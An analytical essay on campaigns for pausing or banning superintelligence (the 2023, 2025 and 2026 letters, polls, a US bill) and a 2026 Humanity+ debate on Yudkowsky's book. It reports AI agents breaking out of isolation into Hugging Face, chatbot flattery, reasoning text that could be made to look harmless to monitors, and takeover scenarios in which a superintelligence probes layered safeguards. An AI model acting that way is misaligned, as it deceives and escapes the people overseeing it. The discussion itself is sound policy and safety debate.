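The institute has defined superintelligence in two ways. Its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The preamble, which a reader reposted as *Statement on Superintelligence*, describes companies that want AI to significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" such tasks. An AI that beat everyone at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks would meet the first definition but not the second. The difference mattered little in a petition, but if the prohibition became law, a company with such a system would want to know whether it was breaking it.

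In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a third letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical tools and institutions that people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

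| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | AI companies, or governments if companies do not | Not stated | The US government, with other countries |
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing for now |
| For how long | At least six months | No fixed term | Not stated |
| What would end it | No stated condition | At the earliest, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |

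The third letter is the mildest, but it calls for a way to check that a rival has really paused. The first letter took this for granted when it asked for a verifiable pause, though nobody had such a method in 2023. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, they score 3 each, and if both race, they score 1 each. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. If they could check on each other, each could agree to slow down only as long as the other did. But this helps only companies that would rather slow down together than race together. A company that thinks it can win the race safely may not want the agreement.

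akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signers on the day the letter came out. It had 1,134 entries, and 267 of them were anonymous. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly earlier or later count by company, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These are small shares, but the signers included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. One OpenAI signer was looking forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and promised to fight any attempt to pause for ever.

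Soares went through the letter clause by clause and thought it far too soft. It opens with the statement that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", although experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is a few per cent or more than 90. If engineers disagreed in the same way about a bridge's chance of collapsing, he argued, the authorities would close it at once. He also thought the "security measures" mentioned in the letter would be useless against a machine rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the letter's vagueness because it let people with different views of the danger sign. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would use it.

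### Who signed in 2025, and why

The 2025 statement had the widest support of the three. In a later newsletter, the Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The campaign had moved far from the Extropians list, as the title of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shows.

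The AI researchers who signed objected mainly to how superintelligence was being pursued. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people before anyone advances towards superintelligence. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own leaders thought their product might cause human extinction. He denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense".

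Several clergy signed, including Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Pope on AI. The evangelical leader Walter Kim also objected to the means, asking for "clear and morally informed parameters" and praising what AI could do to relieve suffering. Another evangelical, Johnnie Moore, went further and called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", because less powerful tools could cure diseases. The actor Stephen Fry said that people could, by definition, neither understand nor control a superintelligence. If he is right about the definition, scientists can never honestly agree that superintelligence is controllable, and the statement in effect calls for a permanent ban.

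Signers on the left and centre-left included Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Robinson wanted AI to help reduce inequality and protect the planet, and thought the pursuit of superintelligence would undermine "our common humanity". The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed. Four months earlier, he had said in Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies raise money and gain status. He could consistently hold both views, since a ban would make the promise of superintelligence worth less to investors, although the petition also adds to the talk about superintelligence.

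In March 2026 the institute published a longer declaration, and its main demand was again a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and public support. According to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organisers and media figures from the Trump movement attended one of the meetings that produced the 30-point platform.

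In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas sees a new political division between an "up wing", which dreams of overcoming all natural limits, and a "down wing". He traces the up wing to early transhumanism. The division explains how Bannon and Rice could end up on the same side. But it does not fit Moore, who wants companies to develop powerful medical AI quickly, or Yudkowsky, who hopes people will overcome many natural limits but wants governments to forbid superintelligence.

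### Bannon, Allen and the single enemy

Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, had been warning his *War Room* audience about AI before he signed. Joe Allen, one of the programme's editors, supplied much of the theory. He told Salon that the right was divided between people on the fringe who took the singularity "entirely too seriously" and ordinary conservatives who knew or cared little about the technology. He also said that Bannon did not mean his language about Musk and other technology billionaires literally.

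Allen regards superintelligence and transhumanism as parts of one project. Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming* reports that he defined transhumanism on Nicole Shanahan's programme *Back to the People* as the drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". His book *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), describes it as a merger of humankind with "the Machine". On this account, a more capable AI gives humankind a more powerful machine to merge with, so opponents of the merger have reason to oppose the AI too.

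Joe Allen adds a religious argument in *Techno-Religion Will Snare the Unbeliever* (2024). He expects cults to form around AI systems and to grow into full religions as the systems become more sophisticated. Christians who denied that the Roman emperor was a god still had to live under his rule. Similarly, people who do not believe in "digital gods" might have to live under a "cyborg theocracy" if enough powerful people did believe. This resembles Jaron Lanier's worry about technologists who build a god and keep ownership of it. Both arguments hold even if the machine is much less intelligent than its worshippers think.

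The claim that there is only one enemy fits Ray Kurzweil, who wants people to merge with superintelligence, and Musk's hopes for brain implants, but not I. J. Good or a company that builds AI for profit. Yudkowsky, like Allen, wants to stop superintelligence, but he also wants to make people more intelligent, so by Allen's definition he is a transhumanist and one of the people Allen is fighting.

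The 2025 statement avoids this quarrel because it does not mention implants, genetic engineering or any other way of changing people. If scientists one day agreed that they could build a safe superintelligence, that would answer Russell's objection but not Allen's. Bannon and Allen could still try to withhold the public support that the second condition requires.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thought the 2025 statement had exposed a division among people who worry about AI safety. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* describes Camp A as people who think superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or competition with China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, as had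 members of both camps. When Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, none signed.

Tegmark thinks the camps also disagree about regulation. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts approve them. He expects this approach to lead to powerful AI tools but no superintelligence until somebody can meet the standards, which may be impossible.

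Several people objected in the comments. One thought the question in the title would push people into two hostile groups. Another objection was that Camp B includes both people who never want superintelligence and people who want it once it is safe. Some commenters answered that both groups would do the same things for now, since neither can get what it wants without first stopping the race. That is mostly true, but people who want superintelligence eventually, including many transhumanists, would not want to support measures that ruled it out permanently.

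A commenter who works at OpenAI refused to sign because nobody has agreed on what superintelligence is, or on how working towards it differs from ordinary AI research. The commenter expected a prohibition to make safety worse by driving companies or countries to develop it in secret. Tegmark answered that people first agree that they need a law and leave the definitions to experts. Many laws come about this way, but the effect of this one would depend heavily on the definition. If an ordinary research system could become superintelligent within weeks, as believers in a fast intelligence explosion expect, a ban that applied only to the finished machine would come too late. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) avoids this problem by calling for an international ban on all more powerful AI systems, which would also stop much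 harmless work.

Another commenter pointed out that the statement does not mention laws. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California restrained research on recombinant DNA without a law. But few laboratories could do that research, and they were not spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

The demand for public support also met resistance. One commenter would gladly have signed a statement with only the first condition, but objected that many people had opposed good things such as the smallpox vaccine, seat belts and unleaded petrol. Someone replied that humanity could have a say without holding a referendum on everything. The examples also differ from superintelligence in that a country can repeal a seat belt law it regrets.

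A commenter who leaned towards Camp A complained that Yudkowsky's plan for a treaty ignored the state of the world, with Russia at war and China threatening Taiwan. The commenter would have found a narrower agreement, like those that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, easier to take seriously. Others suggested a third group, who are unsure whether anyone can stop the race or align a superintelligence, and so want to support work on both. One commenter called this group "fake" because, in their experience, almost everyone who claimed to belong to it really supported racing.

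The July 2026 letter makes Tegmark's division harder to apply. Amodei was running a company in the race and had not signed in 2025, yet he signed a letter that said competition made it hard to slow down. Perhaps he would always have preferred Camp B's policy if everyone else adopted it. Or perhaps a company gives up little by asking the government for tools that it may never have to use.

### How transhumanists answered

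Three days after the 2025 statement, a writer who calls artificial minds our "mind children" attacked it in Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025). The article makes four arguments against a ban:

1. The 2023 letter achieved nothing, and this one would fail too, because investors and armies want superintelligence.
2. If Western countries did ban it, China, rogue states or criminals would build it instead.
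3. The only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one.
4. Creating such minds is humanity's cosmic duty.

The first argument is about whether a ban will happen, and the second is about what would follow if it did. The second is strong against a ban that only Western countries join, but the statement does not propose such a ban. It is also much more plausible for China than for criminals, who would need enormous numbers of advanced chips. The third assumes that people know how to build a good superintelligence, and the statement calls for scientists to establish that first. The writer says that the fourth would make it "mandatory" to oppose any ban, so even a perfectly enforced worldwide treaty would not satisfy everyone who shares this view.

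Zoltan Istvan, an American writer who founded the Transhumanist Party in 2014 and ran for president as its candidate in 2016, had made a form of the second argument in a 2015 essay for the online magazine *Motherboard*. He predicted an international arms race to build a superintelligence and wanted America to win it, which would put him in Tegmark's Camp A. The US Transhumanist Party is harder to place. Its core ideals include both much longer lives and the use of science, technology and rational discussion to reduce existential risks. A member could cite the first to argue for hurrying and the second to argue for a pause.

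David Wood chairs the discussion group London Futurists, and Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* identifies him as an avowed transhumanist. He tried to remove the reason for the race to build AGI. Wood's *The Singularity Principles* argues that people who want what AGI promises are tempted to look for mistakes in the warnings of Yudkowsky and Bengio so that they can continue with a clear conscience. He thinks that other forms of advanced AI could deliver the same benefits without the danger, and that developers would then change course willingly. This might persuade someone who mainly wants a cure for ageing, but it would not persuade a general who wants a machine that can outthink the enemy unless the safer AI could do that too.

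### The exchange in *Persuasion*

In the magazine *Persuasion*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Yudkowsky has proposed his own treaty. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, made a similar case on national security grounds. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that would take away every state's sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it (Browne, 2026).

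Browne's argument holds if governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence would have a very strong interest in building it first, and could ruin the agreement even if it were wrong. This is one reason the treaty's supporters need scientific agreement about the danger as well as diplomacy.

A reply in Persuasion accepted that governments should test and approve the more powerful systems, but rejected the rest of Miotti's case. It argued that AI saving humanity is a much more plausible prediction than AI destroying it. AI might help someone design a deadly virus, but it might also help design a universal vaccine, deflect an asteroid or prevent a famine, so a ban could deprive people of tools they need to survive.

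Both predictions could be true, however, and a machine able to save humanity would probably also be able to destroy it. How much risk a delay would add depends on the threat. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs hit the Earth about 66 million years ago, so waiting 20 years for an asteroid shield adds hardly any risk. The critic's argument is stronger for a pandemic, which could start next year, but only if the vaccine requires a superintelligence and not one of the narrower tools that the signers of the 2025 statement want to keep.

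The critic also denies that machines can improve themselves without limit and, like Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker, that "intelligence" is one measurable thing. Programmers have used computers to write and translate programs since the earliest high-level languages, and asking a chatbot for something in English is only the latest step. But in every earlier step, a person decided what the program should do. The worry about automated AI research is that machines will decide that too. Even if improvement has limits, it could level off far above human ability, as Scott Alexander argued in answer to Pinker.

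The reply also treats it as reassuring that users can now read the "thinking" that chatbots display before they answer. This is useful evidence, and more than users of older neural networks had. But the model also generates this text, which may leave out what led to the answer, and a machine of the kind Bostrom feared would have a reason to make the text look harmless.

### What the polls can show

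The Future of Life Institute published a national poll of Americans with the 2025 statement. Greg Colbourn quotes the findings in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Only 5 per cent supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", and 64 per cent thought that developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe. Hardin's announcement adds that 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, but does not give the poll's sample size or dates.

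The wording of the questions is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. With a random sample of 1,000, the usual margin of error for a result of 64 per cent is about three points, which would still leave a clear majority. But "fast, unregulated development" combines two things, and people may dislike one but accept the other. Asking whether something dangerous should be "proven" safe first also makes it easy to say yes. The result might be different if the question mentioned a delay to new medicines or the possibility that China would go ahead.

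Tegmark said in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, but the remainder would include people who had no opinion or who wanted fast development with some regulation. The 64 per cent figure is a better estimate of support for the statement's first condition.

Even that figure does not measure how much people care. A voter may tell a pollster that superintelligence should wait, then choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration. A poll of Americans also cannot establish "strong public buy-in" for a decision that would affect everyone on Earth. The statement does not specify whose support counts, how much is enough or who would measure it.

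### Late 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 changed how some company leaders talked. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused some of its training. He said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in. The headline of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for Washington's help with a plan to slow down.

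In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI wrote a letter urging the companies to coordinate among themselves without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies would have to agree to restrain competition, which may break antitrust law, as one of the OpenAI signers of the July letter had pointed out.

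In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would do three things:

- prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems
- pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules
- create a new Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI

The bill would give legal force to both the pause called for in 2023 and the prohibition called for in 2025. Sanders later called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass these measures, along with a moratorium on data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari also wanted a pause and a ban, and said that Congress could not wait until 2027. Geoffrey Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

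Ansari and Sanders were responding to Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, who had written that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Wang wanted the industry to take a different path but did not offer to stop training models. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed the omission. He wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a similar halt with China, and he thought elected governments, rather than the industry, should make the decision.

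Not everyone on the left agreed about the danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming, and that the real threat was the "technofascists" who control the software. Although Sanders accepts that superintelligence is a risk, they could both support an agency with power over the AI companies, but would disagree about what it should do first.

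If passed, the bill would bind companies in the United States but not their Chinese competitors. Fithian's negotiated halt would cover both, but each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. The employees who signed in July had asked for tools to do this because none existed yet.

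## The Humanity+ debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a worldwide halt to superintelligence in an online discussion with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and longtime leader of Humanity+. The four had known one another since the days of the Extropians list. Humanity+ hosted the event, and Ray Kurzweil opened it in an interview with Vita-More. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), she told people to expect "better questions—not reassurances".

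The conversation lasted about 70 minutes and had no moderator. The fullest written account is an unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). Two other accounts come from one side of the argument. The Mindplex reporter, who supports building AI, missed the event and wrote from the video released later that month. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project introduces the recording by arguing against Yudkowsky and says his metaphors "collapse possibility into inevitability".

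### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky was defending the book he had published with Nate Soares four months earlier. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, compare its output with examples, nudge the numbers to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times.
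2. Nobody chooses what each number does, so nobody can read a system's goals from the numbers or write in better ones. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training.
3. A system that becomes much more capable will therefore almost certainly pursue things its makers did not intend.
4. Very few of these things require humans to stay alive, but nearly all of them require matter and energy that humans use.
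5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humans.
6. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die.

*Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, explains the first step. AI systems are code running on computers, but many of the assumptions people make about handcrafted software don't hold for them. When an accounting program adds up a column wrongly, a programmer can look for the faulty line, but there is usually no such line to find when a chatbot gives bad advice.

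More argued against Yudkowsky in the debate, but one of his examples supports the second and third steps. He complained that chatbots increasingly flatter people by praising their questions and telling them how right they are. Presumably no company set out to build a flatterer, but companies rewarded answers that users liked, and users like flattery. Sandberg advised telling the chatbot to stop. This often works, but Yudkowsky worries about a machine that has its own reasons to ignore the instruction.

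A review in Lawfare argues that the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third matters because weaker systems might fail in ways that people survive and learn from. More told Yudkowsky that he found the argument compelling as storytelling but not as proof, and that the book's scenarios had a predetermined conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, also complain that the book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect.

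Nobody can observe a superintelligence before it exists, so people on both sides have to argue partly from analogies and stories. These could justify serious worry, but it is much harder to see how they could justify the near certainty of the title.

### Would many different AIs turn against people?

More asked why AIs with different starting points, training and pressures should all end up hostile to humans. He thought some might make trade-offs between their goals or settle for results that were good enough.

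Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to people, would look the same to people as an AI with one. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you personally a billion dollars. On this view, AIs could differ greatly from one another and nearly all still lack concern for people. More's objection would be stronger if some fairly common kinds of training reliably produced that concern, but neither man could show whether they do.

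More had another argument, which Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, summarises in *AI Apocalypse* (2023). There would probably be many competing AIs with conflicting goals, so none could dominate. Comparative advantage would also give them a reason to trade with people. This is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. If a machine can write 100 programs or grow 10 tonnes of wheat in a day, and a person can write one program or grow one tonne, the machine gives up ten programs for each tonne and the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person grows the wheat and sells it for, say, five programs a tonne.

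The principle assumes that neither side can take what the other has. It also does not guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, particularly if the machine can use the farmland more profitably. Competition among the strong does not always protect the weak either. Rival European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African government took part.

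In another 2023 essay, More listed eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, including that the AI be agentic, self-improving, deceptive, uncontrollable and unique. If all eight are necessary and each independently has an even chance of being met, the chance of catastrophe is only one in 256. David Wood, the London Futurists chair, replied in *The rise of AI* (2023) that AI could go disastrously wrong in many separate ways, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs. Ten independent ways with a 2 per cent chance each would give an 18 per cent chance of disaster.

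In a comment, More conceded that he had been uneasy about multiplying probabilities and said his essay had ended up giving his own list of obstacles to disaster instead. He accepted Wood's method for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the specific scenario in which a machine kills everyone. Krishnan's conditions are not independent in any case, because a deceptive machine is harder to control. Yudkowsky would also remove the word "unique" from them.

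Sandberg offered a more hopeful comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours only whatever leaves more descendants, so in a sense people descend from single-celled paperclip maximisers. Yet selection "totally lost control" of humans, who care about music and friendship and often choose to have no children. AI might likewise grow into something much richer than its makers intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful but also horrifying, and that he did not want to bet on a blind process. The comparison also supports Yudkowsky's side because humans building AI would be in the position of natural selection, the process that lost control.

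### Do language models lead there?

More doubted that large language models would ever become superintelligent. He said that they were reaching the limits of growth, that developers were running out of good text to train them on, and that they had not yet done anything truly novel. The last claim is no longer true if OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is correct.

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on language models. When More asked whether the danger was specific to current training methods, Yudkowsky answered that any "black-box" method, meaning one whose results people cannot inspect and understand, would produce very similar problems. By this argument, if language models stop improving and developers build the next kind of AI with another black-box method, humanity will gain some time but still face the same problem.

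According to Mindplex, other participants expected developers to use language models as tools to build something different, and thought real AGI might be a "white box", a transparent system that reasons as a scientist does. Yudkowsky once hoped for this too, since his Friendly AI was meant to be designed cleanly from scratch. He now thinks even a white-box project might fail because the people in the field have handled the technology so badly. He would not trust current AI companies to align a completely transparent system.

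The Mindplex reporter instead answers that every sufficiently complex system, including another person, is a black box to some degree. This is true, but people have unusually good means of guessing what is going on in another human mind because their own works in much the same way, and a friend they misjudge cannot kill everyone on Earth.

### Layers of imperfect safeguards

Sandberg agreed that nobody could prove a messy system perfectly safe. He pointed out that human brains are messy too, with unclear and changeable objectives, and he thought several layers of defence might make AI safe enough. This is the Swiss cheese model, named after slices whose holes rarely line up. The layers might include careful training, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach and a way to switch it off. If each of five layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all five fail together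 once in 100,000 times.

The difficulty is the assumption that the layers fail independently. Safety engineers use the model for accidents, but a superintelligence might search for the holes. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that it can get through every defence people know how to build, the risk stays above 5 per cent however many such layers they add. One layer is research that tries to read what a neural network is thinking. Stellar Moments reports that Yudkowsky compares this to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, when the alien is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

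Sandberg conceded that layered defenses would fail eventually, and thought the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. He distinguished nuclear weapons, which require top-down control, from computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without anyone being in charge. He placed AI between the two. Supporters of his approach speak of a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI.

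Defences against viruses improve because defenders survive each attack and can study it, so the approach suits dangers that people can survive the first time. Sandberg was more worried in the near term about malicious people with AI tools than about superintelligence. He said he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon with a language model's help, and that a dismissive biosecurity researcher went pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been reading. The researcher's alarm does not show that the weapon would have worked.

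The break-in at Hugging Face six months later supports Sandberg in one respect, because the damage was limited and OpenAI had time to respond. But at least two layers had failed, the agents' isolation and the company's own monitoring.

### Is an enforced treaty worse than the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to ban building superintelligence. The signatories would gather the most powerful computer chips in places that inspectors could monitor. Their book suggests a very low legal limit on unmonitored private ownership, perhaps eight of the best chips of 2024.

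Vita-More asked what Yudkowsky would do about people who ignored such an agreement. He described a scenario in which the United States and China agree to stop but North Korea goes ahead. The two powers then destroy North Korea's data centres with conventional bombs, because they are "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". He said he would call this a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

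The book describes the competition to build superintelligence as a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, according to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*. If every government believed that, none would want to build superintelligence, and there would be no need to bomb anyone. The threat of force is meant for governments that disagree about the danger. Such a government might see the bombing as an attack on a harmless industry, and North Korea has nuclear weapons.

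According to More, preventing AI development everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which he considered an existential threat to human freedom. In 2023 he had raised the practical objections that China and Russia would probably not comply and that a temporary halt could leave a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving while AI research stands still. If the computing power a given sum buys doubled every two years, developers could train systems with 32 times as much computing power for the same money once a ten-year halt ended. A treaty that controlled chips as well as research would reduce this problem, but it would need more of the supervision he fears.

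In his exchange with Wood, he said he would still hold the makers and users of AI liable for harm under existing law, including product recalls, contract law and insurance. He distrusts a central AI regulator because agencies have their own incentives and often end up serving the industries they oversee. Wood had argued in his post that regulators should treat "harm" and "ruin" differently, allowing local mistakes and learning from them but setting stricter rules where a mistake could be global. Liability would have given OpenAI a reason to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, but it gives a company no reason to prevent a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

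Sandberg took treaties more seriously than More did. He said that boring 100-page documents that nobody outside the building wants to read have enormous influence on what governments do. He was less sure that anyone could enforce this one, because nuclear weapons require huge enrichment plants while AI keeps becoming smaller and more efficient. Yudkowsky's joke about this trend, "Moore's Law of Mad Science," is that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the required IQ were 160 today, about one person in 30,000 could do it. In 45 years it would be 130, and about one in 44 could.

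Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, thinks a treaty could bring about the worst outcome. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a four-hour discussion with Yudkowsky in which Miller argued that a pause would make a single dominant superintelligence more likely, because a secret project or the authority enforcing the treaty could build one after all the competitors had closed. Yudkowsky would have less reason to care how many superintelligences there are, since he expects the first uncontrolled one to kill everyone whether or not it has rivals.

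A person who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should probably accept his treaty too, because almost any treaty is better than extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is about 1 per cent could reasonably be more afraid of worldwide surveillance and a war between nuclear powers.

### Making people smarter instead

Yudkowsky has some hope for making humans more intelligent. A lot of people start out friendly, he said, and one can tell whether they have become smarter. He does not think that getting "a little baby AI" to say the right things shows whose side it will be on once it is vastly smarter than its makers.

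He does not expect enhanced humans to compete with superintelligence. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, he and Soares compare the idea to building cyborg horses in 1908 to race the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but the car will be ready long before it. They also argue that connecting a brain to the internet is less of an advance than it sounds, because a screen already puts information into the brain quite well. Loading knowledge faster than a person can read would require scientists to know how brains store beliefs and skills. If they partly worked this out, AI researchers might use the discovery first. This directly challenges Kurzweil and More, who hope that people will merge with their machines before losing control of them.

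Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people for another purpose, to solve the alignment problem. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that the problem is solvable but that present researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from an attractive mistake, much as alchemists kept believing they were close to making gold. People slightly more capable than Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves, and could then design an aligned superintelligence instead of growing one. This would take years or decades, so governments would have to close the AI companies first.

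Evolution may also have left few easy ways to make people smarter. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses "Algernon's law", which holds that if a simple change to the brain increased intelligence without drawbacks, evolution would probably have made it already. The law has exceptions. For instance, a change may have required too much energy when food was scarce but be practical today.

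Sandberg prefers brain emulation because an emulated person should at first have ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky was fairly receptive and imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would modify one of their number, observe the result and proceed very carefully. People do know more about human motives than about those of a new kind of machine. But humans deceive each other too, and some have seemed decent until they had power. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it is reasonable to worry about a power grab. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

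### Obedience or coexistence

Vita-More thought that people should give machines' preferences some weight instead of only restraining them. She argued that an AI's ability to express preferences may be enough to give it moral standing, even if nobody can show that it is conscious. She also argued on practical grounds that relationships need some flexibility, since people stop trading with someone who takes all the gains. Stellar Moments credits her with the term "bilateral alignment" for this approach.

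Even supporters of AI held different views on machine consciousness. Peter Voss, an AI developer who introduced the discussion, said there was no scientific test for consciousness but believed that language models were already conscious. He pointed to the million or more people who use them as therapists, which shows that people find the models helpful but not that the models feel anything. Kurzweil predicted only that people would come to treat AIs as conscious, whether or not anyone had proved that they were.

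"We're all good people," Vita-More told the others. "We're not aligned." The Mindplex reporter liked this remark and took it to mean that humans should learn to live with some misalignment in machines too. He thinks AIs will find ways to free themselves if people treat them as slaves, so peace will have to depend on trade and mutual concessions.

The four friends can disagree safely because they share most human motives and none of them could overpower the rest of humanity. Concessions make sense between parties that need something from each other. If a superintelligence needed nothing from people, their earlier generosity would protect them only if the machine cared about that generosity, and making it care is the alignment problem. Yudkowsky's plans for Friendly AI showed that he is not asking for an obedient slave either. Vita-More's moral argument does not depend on any of this. If AIs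 have interests, people should take those interests into account even if people get nothing in return.

### Predictions, values and politics

Near the end of the discussion, Yudkowsky said that he and the others had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". One test of this is whether a dispute would continue if all four agreed about what would happen.

| Dispute | Kind of disagreement | What could change people's minds |
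|---|---|---|
| Would different AIs all harm people? | Facts | How differently trained systems behave as they become more capable |
| Do language models lead to superintelligence? | Facts | What the next models can do |
| Are layered safeguards enough? | Mostly facts, partly how much risk is acceptable | Whether defences hold against systems that try to defeat them |
| Is an enforced treaty worse than the danger? | Facts, values and politics | Better estimates of the danger, though only in part |
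| Is enhancing people safer? | Mostly facts | Whether it works in time and leaves motives intact |
| Should machines obey or coexist? | Values and facts | Evidence about whether machines have interests |

Yudkowsky is right about most of this list, but not the treaty. Even if he and More both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, More might still oppose a worldwide enforcement authority because he gives freedom more weight. More wrote in 2000 that mere survival was inadequate without it. He also trusts courts and markets more than government agencies, which is a political judgement about institutions. His argument that people are dying of ageing while they wait also raises a question of values, because it requires weighing those deaths against a danger to everyone.

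None of the four objects to a posthuman future as such. More and Vita-More have promoted one for decades, and Sandberg would like people to be able to run their minds on computers. Yudkowsky wants to stop today's AI companies, but also wants people to become smarter than Einstein and eventually to build a superintelligence that is on their side. The book's website tells readers who dislike human enhancement that they can still "shake hands" with its authors on closing the companies, and argue later about whether to ban enhancement or subsidise it. Joe Allen could accept that offer, but if the halt succeeded, he and Yudkowsky would disagree about enhancement.

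## Bostrom's 2026 argument that delay costs lives

In the January debate, Max More complained that people are dying of ageing while they wait for AGI. Early in 2026, Nick Bostrom took up the same complaint in a working paper and tried to calculate how long a wait would be worth the lives lost. This surprised readers who knew him for the warnings in his 2014 book.

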